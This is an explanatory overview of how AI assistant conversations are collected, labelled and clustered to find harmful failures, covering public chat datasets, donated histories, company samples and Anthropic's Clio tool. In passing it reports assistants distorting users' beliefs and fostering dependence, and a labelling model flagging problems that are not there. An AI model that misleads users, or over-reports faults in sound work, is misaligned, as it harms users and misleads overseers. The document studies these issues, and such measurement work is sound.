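# Classifying AI assistant conversations by task, stakes and context to find harmful failures

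## What these classifications are and what counts as a failure

People type requests in ordinary language to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, asking for help with nearly anything, including recipes, broken spreadsheets, rashes and contracts. The companies that run these assistants, and outside researchers, want to know what the conversations are about and how often they go wrong. Nobody can read millions of transcripts, so the companies and researchers sort them into categories, mostly by having a language model (the kind of program behind the assistants) read and label each conversation. Economists use the results to see which occupations rely on AI. The results can also help find conversations in which the assistant harms the person who asked for help, which is a narrower and harder task.

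That work has four stages: collecting conversations, labelling them, identifying which ones failed, and comparing the labelling schemes to see which offers the most direct way to find the harmful failures. Mistakes in one stage carry into the next. For example, labelling can't uncover a conversation that was never collected.

### Sorting conversations

A usage-context taxonomy sorts conversations into categories by what the user is doing, what is at stake and the circumstances. One conversation can belong to several categories. In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) identified 57 types of request from 1,193 public conversations and grouped them under six broad modes, such as information seeking and content creation. Their scheme covers only what the user asks the system to do. Topic, tone, satisfaction and possible harm are added as separate layers.

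Each of those layers is a facet, which is a question the classifier answers about every conversation, using a fixed set or scale of answers. "What language is this in?" and "How many turns did it take?" are both facets. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied 17 facets to 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Some of these facets have named categories and others have a numerical scale.

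A slice is all the conversations that share a label or a combination of labels. For example, all conversations in Portuguese form a slice, and the ones about income tax form a smaller slice within it. Three facets with ten answers each give a thousand combinations, and most of them probably have too few conversations to give a reliable failure rate. This puts a practical limit on how narrow slices can be.

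Stakes are how severe, widespread and hard to undo the consequences of an error would be. Shao and colleagues contrast copyediting an email with drafting a legal contract. Their classifier takes into account whether the user could reverse a mistake, who outside would see it, and how much disruption or loss it could cause. The user's situation is separate from the stakes and covers circumstances that change which answers are safe, such as distress, illness, debt or reliance on the assistant. For example, fasting tips may suit a healthy adult but injure someone with diabetes, even though both asked the same question.

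A demographic breakdown compares results between groups that differ in age, sex, ethnicity, country, education or similar traits. For example, it might check whether an assistant gives worse tax advice to people over 65 than to people under 35. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, object that most tests of AI models assume a single "universal" user, when real users differ in demographics, expertise and psychological state. Their list does not separate lasting traits from states that may pass in a week. Whether traits or states better predict harm is an empirical question.

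### An invented conversation

In an invented example, a tenant tells an assistant that they have lost their job and are sleeping badly, pastes in a court summons and asks for a reply letter. The summons gives the tenant ten days to answer, but the assistant writes a polished, courteous letter which states that the tenant will answer within thirty days. The tenant says thanks and closes the window.

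The error is realistic. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives a similar constructed example, in which a tenant's landlord will not repair the heat and a chatbot tells the tenant that people "generally have 30 days" to file a claim. The answer names no jurisdiction, statute or forum, so it has no basis for any deadline. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), attorneys with expertise in immigration, foreclosure and personal injury reviewed chatbots' legal advice. They found it incomplete, inaccurate, misleading and at times dangerous, with faults that included incorrect statements about legal processes. Expert review like this shows that such errors happen, but it is a poor guide to how often they happen to real tenants.

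A classifier would label the conversation differently depending on the facet. By task it is letter writing, which puts it in the same group as birthday invitations. By topic it is housing law, by stakes it ranks near the top, and by situation it comes from someone under strain. There is almost no information for classifying it by demographics, because the tenant never gives an age, sex or level of schooling.

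### Failure, harm and friction

A failure is a conversation in which the assistant did not give the user what they needed, whether or not the user noticed. A harmful failure is one that damages, or is likely to damage, the user's health, money, rights, safety or judgement. For example, a recipe that leaves chicken half raw is a harmful failure, but one that just has far too much salt is not. The tenant's letter is also a harmful failure, since a tenant who misses the court's deadline may lose the case without a hearing.

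Nothing in the tenant's behaviour reveals the problem. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call a failure invisible when the user does not react to it, and their definition includes a user who "may even thank the AI".

Friction is different from failure. Shao and colleagues define it as any event in a conversation that impedes or slows the user's progress, and they found it in 49.7% of the conversations they studied. Some of it was productive because it led to clarification, refinement or learning. Counting friction as failure would wrongly include someone who argues with an assistant for six turns but gets a working spreadsheet, and it would miss the failure over the tenant's summons, which involved no friction.

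Failure and harm can also occur separately, and *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, treats them as different events. For example, a friend might compare the tenant's letter with the summons and correct the date before the mistake does any harm. An assistant can also do exactly what its makers intended, or what a swindler asked of it, and someone still gets hurt. The term "harmful failure" excludes such cases of harm without failure. It includes failures where damage is only likely, because transcripts seldom show what happened next.

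### Why the average misleads

Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations, and consider two slices of them. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Polishing emails | Replying to court papers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 40,000 | 500 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 8% |
| Failures | 4,000 | 40 |
| Users who act on the error | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss when they do | $2 | $3,000 |
| Total loss | $4,000 | $60,000 |

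Court papers account for about 1% of the failures across the two slices and about 94% of the loss. If the failure rate on court papers doubled, the assistant's overall failure rate would rise by 0.04 percentage points, too little to notice on a dashboard. A team that wants fewer failures should therefore work on emails, while a team that wants less harm should work on court papers. A scheme that is good at finding the tasks with the most failures may be bad at finding the tasks where failures do the most harm.

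The 2019 paper *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* showed that large subsets of cases can dominate an overall accuracy score and hide a smaller subset on which the system does badly. Performance differed by as much as 20% on clinically important subsets, and the overall scores were falsely reassuring when nobody had labelled those subsets.

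*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated 1.5 million Claude conversations for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads users to false beliefs or to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the assistant. Software development made up about 40% of the traffic and showed moderate or severe potential in under 1% of cases. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for healthcare and wellness. These are not failure rates, because a conversation can have this potential without the assistant failing or the user being harmed. Software development pulled the average down because it was the most common use and had one of the lowest rates. The most common severe form, distortion of the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, but that would come to about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million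 daily conversations.

### The expected-harm identity

The arithmetic in the table generalises to any number of slices:

expected harm = sum over slices of (share of use × failure rate × chance the user acts on the error × severity)

The result is the average harm per conversation. Each term applies within one slice and depends on the terms before it. The chance of acting is measured among conversations that failed, and severity is the average loss among users who acted. Some of those users will lose nothing, perhaps because a court clerk accepts a late filing, and the average has to include them as zeros. Acting also has to include not doing something because of the failure, as when the tenant relies on the wrong deadline and lets the tenth day pass. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a person who relies on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and so delays seeing a professional.

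Others multiply similar factors. Srivastava multiplies the probability of failure, the probability of harm given failure, and the expected severity, and insists that each factor needs its own evidence. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's failure rate on a test by how common the relevant requests are and by severity, because a frequent, mild harm may matter less than a rare, catastrophic one.

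The identity's weak point is that it needs a single unit of harm. Dollar losses can be added across slices, but an eviction and a worsened depression have no common scale. Srivastava warns against coding such harms as numbers and averaging them, and suggests instead estimating how likely each kind of harm is to reach a stated level. For the tenant, that might be the chance of losing the home. The identity then gives a separate sum for each kind of harm, and somebody still has to decide which kind matters most.

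Yu and colleagues work through one case that shows how little of the product conversation logs can supply. They wanted the yearly copyright liability of a medium-sized chatbot service:

- A published test gave the failure rate, about 0.6%.
- Court filings and takedown notices gave the chance that an infringement ends in litigation, about 0.2%.
- Past damages awards gave a typical loss of $31,591.
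- An assumption about traffic gave 3.65 million queries a year.
- Conversation logs gave only the share of relevant requests, about 1%.

The answer was roughly $10,000. Even the share was a stand-in that covered all attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards, whatever their subject, because no figure existed for copyright alone. The logs were from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from people who received free chatbot access in return for agreeing to publication.

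Severity, the last term in the identity, is the hardest to get from logs, and the terms become easier from right to left. A transcript can show what was at stake, and a labeller can grade that, but the loss itself happens outside the conversation, for example in a courtroom or a hospital. Research on AI safety has mostly not addressed severity. Of the 210 safety tests that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

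The chance that the user acts on the error is nearly as hard to estimate. Shao and colleagues note that people may edit the assistant's text after the session ends, and logs don't record those edits. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, such as actions based on them, and found these in 0.048% of conversations. They think their estimates are probably a lower bound, since people who act on bad guidance may never realise it or return to report it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest experiments that measure changes in what people believe and do. Once an experiment has linked a pattern in the assistant's answers to an effect on people, researchers can search for that pattern with little effort.

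Logs can partly measure the failure rate. Anyone who reads the tenant's transcript can see that the summons gives ten days and the letter gives thirty. If the tenant had described the summons instead of pasting it, the reader would need to know the court and its rules. Sometimes even an expert can't judge the conversation because the purpose of the request is missing. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, gives the example of a user who wants an email asking for an unpaid payment. The email could be part of a phishing scam or a way to handle an awkward conversation with an associate.

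Share of use is the one term that a company can measure directly from its logs, but outsiders mostly can't measure it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that for most types of AI harm, data on use either does not exist or is not public. Without that data, a rise in reported incidents could mean that assistants have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have taken an interest. Nicholas describes how Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions anywhere in the world after researchers found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections. Nobody outside Google could tell whether the block prevented more harm than it caused, because they didn't know how many people had been asking such questions or why.

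## Where the conversations come from and which ones are missing

Researchers outside the AI companies can run a free chatbot and keep the logs, collect chats that users have posted online, or ask people to donate their chat histories. The companies hold far more conversations, but outsiders can't read them, and the companies pick samples to answer their own questions. Each of these methods leaves out some people and some subjects. For example, a conversation with a tenant who has received a court summons would probably never appear in several of the best-known collections. A failure rate therefore depends partly on where the conversations came from.

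### Public collections

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, compared seven public collections:

| Collection | Size | How a conversation got in |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | about 1 million | The user agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| WildChat-4.8M | about 3.2 million public | The same service, extended to July 2025 with newer OpenAI models |
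| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | The user tried one or more of 25 models on a free demonstration site |
| Arena Human Preference 140K | 135,634 votes | The user compared answers from two anonymous models and voted |
| ShareGPT | about 77,000 | The user posted a ChatGPT conversation on ShareGPT.com |
| ShareChat | 143,000 | The user made a link to the conversation public |
| HH-RLHF | about 169,000 | A paid worker chatted under instructions, sometimes to provoke harmful answers |

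WildChat's chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, so its users were probably more technical than the average ChatGPT user. *Adopt != adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), cited by Suh and Chang, also found that WildChat-4.8M's users tend to be more engaged than those of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Engaged users may write clearer requests and catch more mistakes, in which case WildChat would understate how often assistants fail occasional users. But they may also bring harder problems, which would raise the failure rate.

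WildChat's users also knew in advance that strangers might read their chats. *ShareChat* (2025) calls this observer bias and lists it as a weakness of earlier collections. It gives someone with a court summons or a worrying lump good reason to ask elsewhere.

The public version of WildChat-4.8M is about a third smaller than the full set of 4.8 million conversations because its publishers filtered out toxic ones. Such filters may also remove conversations from people who need help, such as someone who pastes in threats from a former partner and asks what to do. WildChat allows comparisons between countries but few other demographic breakdowns. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used country and state metadata to identify 37,845 Australian conversations, but the metadata fields it lists don't include age, sex or education.

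Researchers then narrow the data further. For their study of invisible failures, Potts and Sudhof started from WildChat-1M's 1,039,785 transcripts and kept the 478,498 (46%) in English. They then dropped conversations that consisted of an immediate refusal and those that WildChat's metadata marks as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. These choices are sensible for studying ordinary use, but the results don't cover conversations in other languages or those in which the assistant immediately turned away a person in distress.

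Repetition also skews the raw logs, because one person who pastes the same template a thousand times counts as much as a thousand people who ask one question each. Suh and Chang started with 473,246 English conversations from WildChat-1M, but only 285,771 remained after they removed duplicates, stock opening prompts and texts that also appeared in other collections.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from about 210,000 users between April and August 2023. Many of them presumably wanted to see what the models could do, and a wrong answer to a test question harms nobody. LMSYS-Chat-1M also removed conversations that contained personal information. A summons has a name and an address on it, so the tenant's conversation would have been removed. WildChat blanked out such details and kept the rest.

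ShareChat avoids observer bias because the people in its conversations weren't writing for researchers. It collects conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok that users had made public, using links found in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. But those users chose what to share, and the choice may depend on how the conversation went. People share answers that impressed them or made them laugh. This selection is a bigger problem for measuring failure than a shortage of some topic, because researchers can give a rare topic more weight but can't tell how many dull or embarrassing failures stayed private.

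The public collections are also old. The newest conversations in the table date from October 2025, and WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain conversations with models from 2023 and early 2024. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, so the failure rates in these collections are out of date, though the requests may have changed less.

### Donated histories

Donated histories come closer to everyday use. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on ChatGPT conversations that 73,852 people in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Its figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. Health is the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten. About 7.8% involve politics, government or law, and 53% of those concern the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. In these conversations, roughly 4% of the total or about 140,000, a wrong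 answer could make the user lose money or legal rights. The Rutgers team publishes only totals, so other researchers can't read the conversations to look for failures.

Smaller sets of donated chats show each person's use in more depth. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 paid volunteers in the United States, who wrote more than 1.1 million prompts. In Europe, data protection law entitles people to a copy of their own data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to gather 825,000 interactions from 300 ChatGPT users. Exported chats have the advantage that donors wrote them before anyone asked for them, but people with something to hide can decline to donate.

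The number of donors matters more than the number of messages when the aim is to find rare situations. If one user in a hundred is in serious debt, a sample of 300 donors will include about three such users, however much they write. Their conversations can show how things go wrong, but three people are too few to reliably estimate how often that happens.

Even the number of conversations depends on how researchers divide chats. People often change the subject within one chat, so *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* split longer histories wherever consecutive prompts had few words in common, which gave about 395,000 conversations. If someone asks about a recipe, a rash and a tax form in one chat and gets a wrong answer about the rash, that counts as one failure in one conversation if the chat is kept whole, or one failure in three conversations if it is split by subject.

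### How different the collections are

Suh and Chang tested whether a classifier could identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only what the user wrote. They kept English conversations, deleted giveaways such as the placeholders that some collections use for names, and replaced every assistant reply with the same dummy text. They sampled 50,000 conversations from each collection, using 40,000 to train the classifier, 3,000 to tune it and 7,000 to test it. A language model turned each conversation into a list of numbers, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, predicted the collection from those numbers.

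A classifier identified the right source dataset 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. HH-RLHF, which used paid workers, was the easiest to recognise, at 86.0%. WildChat-4.8M was the hardest, at 25.7%, mostly because the classifier confused it with WildChat-1M. Even so, a classifier choosing between only those two was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A classifier can tell which collection a conversation came from almost as well from the user's first message as from all the user's messages. In a test with WildChat-1M, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, it scored 68.8% with only the first message and 72.5% with all of them. With only the number of turns and words, it scored 38.8%, barely above the 33.3% expected by chance. Converting the text to lower case made almost no difference. Length and capital letters therefore explain little of the difference between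 the collections, which is mostly in what people ask or how they word it.

The obvious explanation is that the collections cover different subjects, and Suh and Chang tested it by matching them. A language model labelled conversations from three collections by function (what the user wants done), topic, and how each follow-up relates to the earlier request, using categories from a project called the AI Observatory. Suh and Chang then selected subsets in which each category was equally common, and in which conversations had the same average number of turns and the same average message length. If subject and length explained the differences, accuracy should have dropped to about 50%. It dropped by 3 to 6 points:

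| Pair | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| WildChat-1M and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% |

They also tried the reverse, selecting subsets that were similar according to the classifier and then comparing their categories. The gap in function between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT shrank from 13.05 points to 1.57, close to the 1.27 points between two random halves of one collection. The classifier had therefore detected most of the differences that the categories capture, as well as many that they miss.

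Researchers often correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it. If WildChat has too few legal questions, they can count each one more heavily until the mix resembles that of ChatGPT. This works only if assistants fail on legal questions about as often in WildChat as on ChatGPT. Suh and Chang's result gives a reason to doubt that, since conversations from different sources still differ after their labels match. For example, the legal questions in one collection might come from law students with hypothetical cases, and those in the other from tenants with real ones.

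An assistant could fail equally often on both collections even though a classifier can tell them apart. The classifier could be relying on a harmless difference, such as one group asking more about Python and another more about Java. If the best possible classifier separates two equally large collections with accuracy *a*, their overlap is 2(1 − *a*). An accuracy of 74.9% therefore means that WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M overlap by at most about half, even after matching. The assistant could fail at any rate on the rest of each collection, so its overall failure rates on the two could be identical or 50 percentage points apart.

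The matching has two further gaps. Suh and Chang matched each category separately, so two collections could have equal shares of health questions and of requests for advice, even if only one has many people asking for advice about their health. Slices are combinations of this kind. The labels also didn't include stakes or the user's situation, so nobody knows whether matching on those would have made the collections more alike.

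Suh and Chang's second experiment comes closer to measuring failure. They trained language models to imitate the users in each collection, then had these simulated users bring the same 100 school maths problems to the same assistants. One assistant, Qwen2.5-14B, solved 26.8% of the problems with simulated ShareChat users but 9.6% with simulated WildChat-1M users. The problems and the assistant were the same, so the difference came from how the simulated users explained what they wanted. The choice of users also affected how the assistants compared. Qwen2.5-14B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B were about level with WildChat-1M users, at 9.6% and 10.0%, but Qwen led by 24.8% to 14.4% with ShareGPT users.

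These numbers don't apply to real conversations. The simulated users had to reveal each problem in turns of 3 to 25 words, which makes the task artificially hard, and both assistants are small and weak by current standards. But the experiment shows that the way users ask can change the success rate almost threefold on the same task. Labels for function and topic would not have revealed the cause, because every conversation was a request to solve a maths problem.

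Suh and Chang also found that a simulated user from one collection was worse at predicting what users in another would write, and that the drop in performance was larger for pairs of collections the classifier could separate more easily (the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the underlying model). Researchers could run the same classifier before applying a failure rate from one collection to another. A high score would suggest that the rate may not carry over well, but it wouldn't measure the error. Suh and Chang point out that the method also doesn't show which collection is the most representative.

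### Company samples and the work filter

Company samples don't depend on volunteers, but they also have gaps. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies that sorted conversations by work activity, with about 1 million conversations each from Anthropic and OpenAI and about 200,000 from Microsoft. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* covers consumer accounts, and Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that its analysis left out minors. The Rutgers figures also leave out minors, so neither source can show how often ChatGPT fails them. A separate study, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), later covered business accounts.

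Outsiders cannot independently check such reports. Anka Reuel of Stanford told the journalist Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, including WildChat, ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The conversations come from about 5,000 people who used 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

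For its first Economic Index, a report on how people use Claude for work, Anthropic kept only conversations about work. The Observatory team applied the same rule to this pool and found that it would drop 48% of the conversations, or about 11,800. The figures in the first two columns below come from MINT Research's news digest *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

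| Content | Among dropped conversations | In the comparison group | Share of all such conversations dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% | 57% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% | 82% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% | 87% |

The digest calls the comparison group "Anthropic's analysis", which could mean either the Observatory conversations that passed the filter or Anthropic's own data. The last column is based on the first reading, and a rough check supports it. If 48% of the pool has a health and relationships rate of 44.2% and the other 52% has a rate of 31.2%, the rate for the whole pool is about 37%. Suh and Chang applied the Observatory's topic categories to three of its seven sources and found rates between 35% and 37%.

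On that reading, the filter removes only a slightly larger share of health and relationship conversations than of conversations in general (57% against 48%). It removes most of the sexual content and harassment. But the health conversations that remain are probably unrepresentative, because a work filter keeps a nurse's request for help with a leaflet about chest pain and removes a man's question about his own chest pain. A failure rate for health calculated from the filtered data would mostly describe people who can recognise a wrong answer.

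Anthropic replies that its reports follow the specific questions of its research teams. The record supports this. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how people use AI across the economy in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*. Axios reported in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that Deep Ganguli, who led the Anthropic team, said when the work came out that they had filtered the sample down to "only conversations that are actually about work". Role-play and conversations about break-ups aren't relevant to a study of occupations. Anthropic later changed its approach. According to MINT Research, the January 2026 edition labels 46% of consumer conversations as work and reports personal and educational use separately.

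The work filter makes the first Economic Index a poor place to look for harm, though it is not evidence that Anthropic was hiding anything. It keeps nearly all of the coding and removes many of the conversations about relationships, where Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential far more often. The 48% figure depends on the Observatory's mix of sources, and the filter would remove a smaller share of a pool with more coding. Guo also notes that people may hold back sensitive conversations from research collections, so the true share of personal use could be higher.

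### Outside researchers and company data

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study their own questions using its conversation data, which Anthropic (2026) believes no AI company had done before. The groups were the Stanford lab of Shao and colleagues; the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, which studied how people feel while using Claude; and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which studied how much time coding tools save. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

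According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), all the conversations came from individual users on the free, Pro and Max plans. METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and only from users who had let Anthropic train its models on their data. Anthropic left out its Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who uses Claude through other companies' products. If a bank's website used Claude to answer customers, for example, the data would not include any bad advice it gave about overdrafts.

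The researchers wrote questions, and Clio, a tool that Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026, used Claude to answer them for every conversation. The researchers received only the resulting categories, short descriptions and counts, and never saw the conversations themselves. Before sharing the descriptions, Anthropic staff checked them and altered or removed some, which affected 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's. Anthropic also withdrew one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories.

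Accounts of what Anthropic removed differ slightly. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies. Anthropic says it shared most of the misuse it found and withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. If Anthropic's account is right, the omission matters little for finding harm to ordinary users, since few of them try to get around safeguards.

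Anthropic chose research groups that it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis and had the final say on which data to share. By contract it could review the results only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude, and the researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings. These terms protect the researchers' conclusions better than they protect the accuracy of the labels, because nobody could open a conversation to check whether Claude had labelled it correctly. Each new version of a question would have needed another privacy review, so the groups tried out their questions on WildChat, where they could read the transcripts. Some of the questions then didn't work as intended on Claude's conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic has published the results of all three studies, so others can reanalyse the counts but can't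 redo the labelling.

Clio's privacy rules also hide rare events. It suppresses any category, or overlap between categories, with too few users. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues found for severe distortion of users' beliefs, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 190 cases. Split across 20 topics, those cases would average fewer than ten per topic, and Clio would probably suppress many of these overlaps. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people in the published results and couldn't, although they linked one category to a well-known open-source project. Anthropic responded that it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in future studies. That will make people harder to identify, but unless samples grow to match, it will also hide more of the small categories where rare, serious harm would show up.

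## How a language model labels conversations, and how reliable the labels are

Clio is an unusually well-documented labelling system because Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) published most of its prompts and the tests they ran on it. Its best-known use is to sort conversations into groups that nobody defined in advance. It can also have a model choose from a fixed list of categories, as most other systems do. Either way, the results depend on how well the model answers each facet's question, and on whether that question has a clear answer.

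### How Clio works

1. Claude answers one question per facet about each conversation, such as what the user wants the assistant to do. The prompt asks for at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details. Ordinary code handles simple facets such as the number of turns.
2. A small separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
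3. An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into *k* clusters. It places *k* centres among them, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret, since they could reveal how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.
4. Claude names each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a short description and a name that set the cluster apart.
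5. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best fit, and renames each category to match what ended up in it. It repeats this until the top level is small enough to browse.

To protect privacy, Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, and Claude removes any cluster descriptions that contain private information. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. When Anthropic investigates abuse, it lifts the minimum cluster sizes and skips Claude's check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

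The whole process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

Claude might summarise the tenant's request as "to draft a reply to a court summons", and Clio might put the conversation in a cluster about legal letters. Neither the summary nor the cluster would mention the wrong deadline, because the question in the first step was about the request. To find the error, researchers would have to ask something else, such as whether the assistant's answer contradicts a document that the user supplied.

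### What the 94% figure measures

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages about 20 broad topics, such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without the list of topics. The researchers then gave it the list and had it assign each cluster to a topic. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and was more than 92% accurate in every language.

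Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 troubling subjects, such as making illegal drugs and performing dangerous medical procedures at home. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's tendency to avoid writing such conversations, which made the test material worse.

The 94% result is good evidence that Clio can recover topics, though the test was fairly easy. Claude both wrote and sorted the conversations, so they were probably tidier than real ones. Each topic also had nearly a thousand conversations on average, so the test gives little evidence about rare topics.

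The 2024 accuracy figures are not evidence of how well the model judges harm, because the tests covered only topics. The researchers could check the topic labels because they had specified each conversation's topic, but they hadn't specified whether the assistant's answer was correct or would hurt anyone. For this reason, Anthropic warns against citing the figures for questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state.

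One of the 2024 tests came closer to measuring harm. Claude and human reviewers each rated how concerning 200 real conversations were, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.84. But a rank correlation only shows that the two sets of ratings put the conversations in a similar order, which is easier when half of the conversations have already set off a safety alarm, as they had here. The scale also measured something other than harmful failures. Its top level was for explicit threats of violence or illegal activities, so the tenant's polite letter would presumably score 1.

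Open-ended questions about harm also tend to make Claude report problems that aren't there. Anthropic reports that if Claude is asked to criticise every conversation, it will do so even where the assistant behaved well. The prompts for naming clusters make this worse because they include an instruction to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Claude can then label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Anthropic advises researchers to always offer an answer such as "nothing notable", and not to use these clusters to measure how common a harm is.

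### Clusters and fixed categories

Clustering is best for finding common patterns that nobody thought to look for. Clio once found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. A model choosing from a fixed list of categories would probably have labeled these conversations as marketing.

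| Kind of harm | Clusters found from the data | Categories fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Common but unforeseen | Can form its own cluster | Goes under "other" or the nearest label |
| Rare but foreseen | Usually disappears into a larger cluster | Can have its own label, but with many false alarms |
| Rare and unforeseen | Usually disappears | Usually disappears |

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare patterns, however serious they are. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so an unusual one joins the nearest large group. If unusual conversations do form a small cluster, Clio drops it or merges it with others.

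Even a common harm can stay hidden if conversations are clustered by the wrong facet. For example, an assistant might often get deadlines wrong in court papers, tax returns and visa applications. Clustering by request would scatter these conversations across three subjects, while clustering by the kind of mistake could bring them together, but only if Claude detected the mistakes.

Researchers can combine the two methods by filtering first and then clustering. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude answer a yes-or-no question about whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, then ran Clio on those that did. A problem too rare to form a cluster among all conversations may be common enough to form one in the filtered set, though researchers still have to guess which topics to filter for.

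Fixed categories are better than clusters for counting conversations. Two runs of Clio on the same data produce different clusters, and small variations in Claude's wording can split one topic into several clusters. Clio also puts each conversation in only one cluster per facet, but Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to describe what each category contains.

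### Messages, conversations and users

Researchers also have to choose whether to label single messages or whole conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of consumer accounts, labelled single messages and gave the model up to ten earlier messages as context. The model needs context because a message such as "make it shorter" is unclear by itself. But some people keep one long ChatGPT conversation going across many subjects, and a single label would describe it poorly.

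A labeller that reads only a limited window of messages misses failures that depend on earlier ones. If the tenant pastes in the summons, then spends a dozen messages on losing the job and not sleeping, and only then asks for the letter, the summons falls outside the window. The labeller gets a well-written letter without the summons that would show its deadline is wrong. The last message can also lead to a wrong label. *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's blog review of the study of the same name, describes trying the published prompt on an invented conversation that was entirely about work but ended with a casual remark. The model labelled it as not work.

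Labelling single messages works well for things that a person may say only once. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labelled messages with three earlier ones as context, and looked for signs such as suicidal or violent thoughts, which a label for the whole conversation can miss. A 2026 study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, labelled messages as asking, doing or expressing and then gave each conversation its most common label. This rule is reasonable for describing use but would be bad for finding harm, because a conversation in which a student asks twelve homework questions and once mentions wanting to die would be labelled as homework.

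Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 of Claude's conversation summaries by hand and found that 96% were accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the requests.

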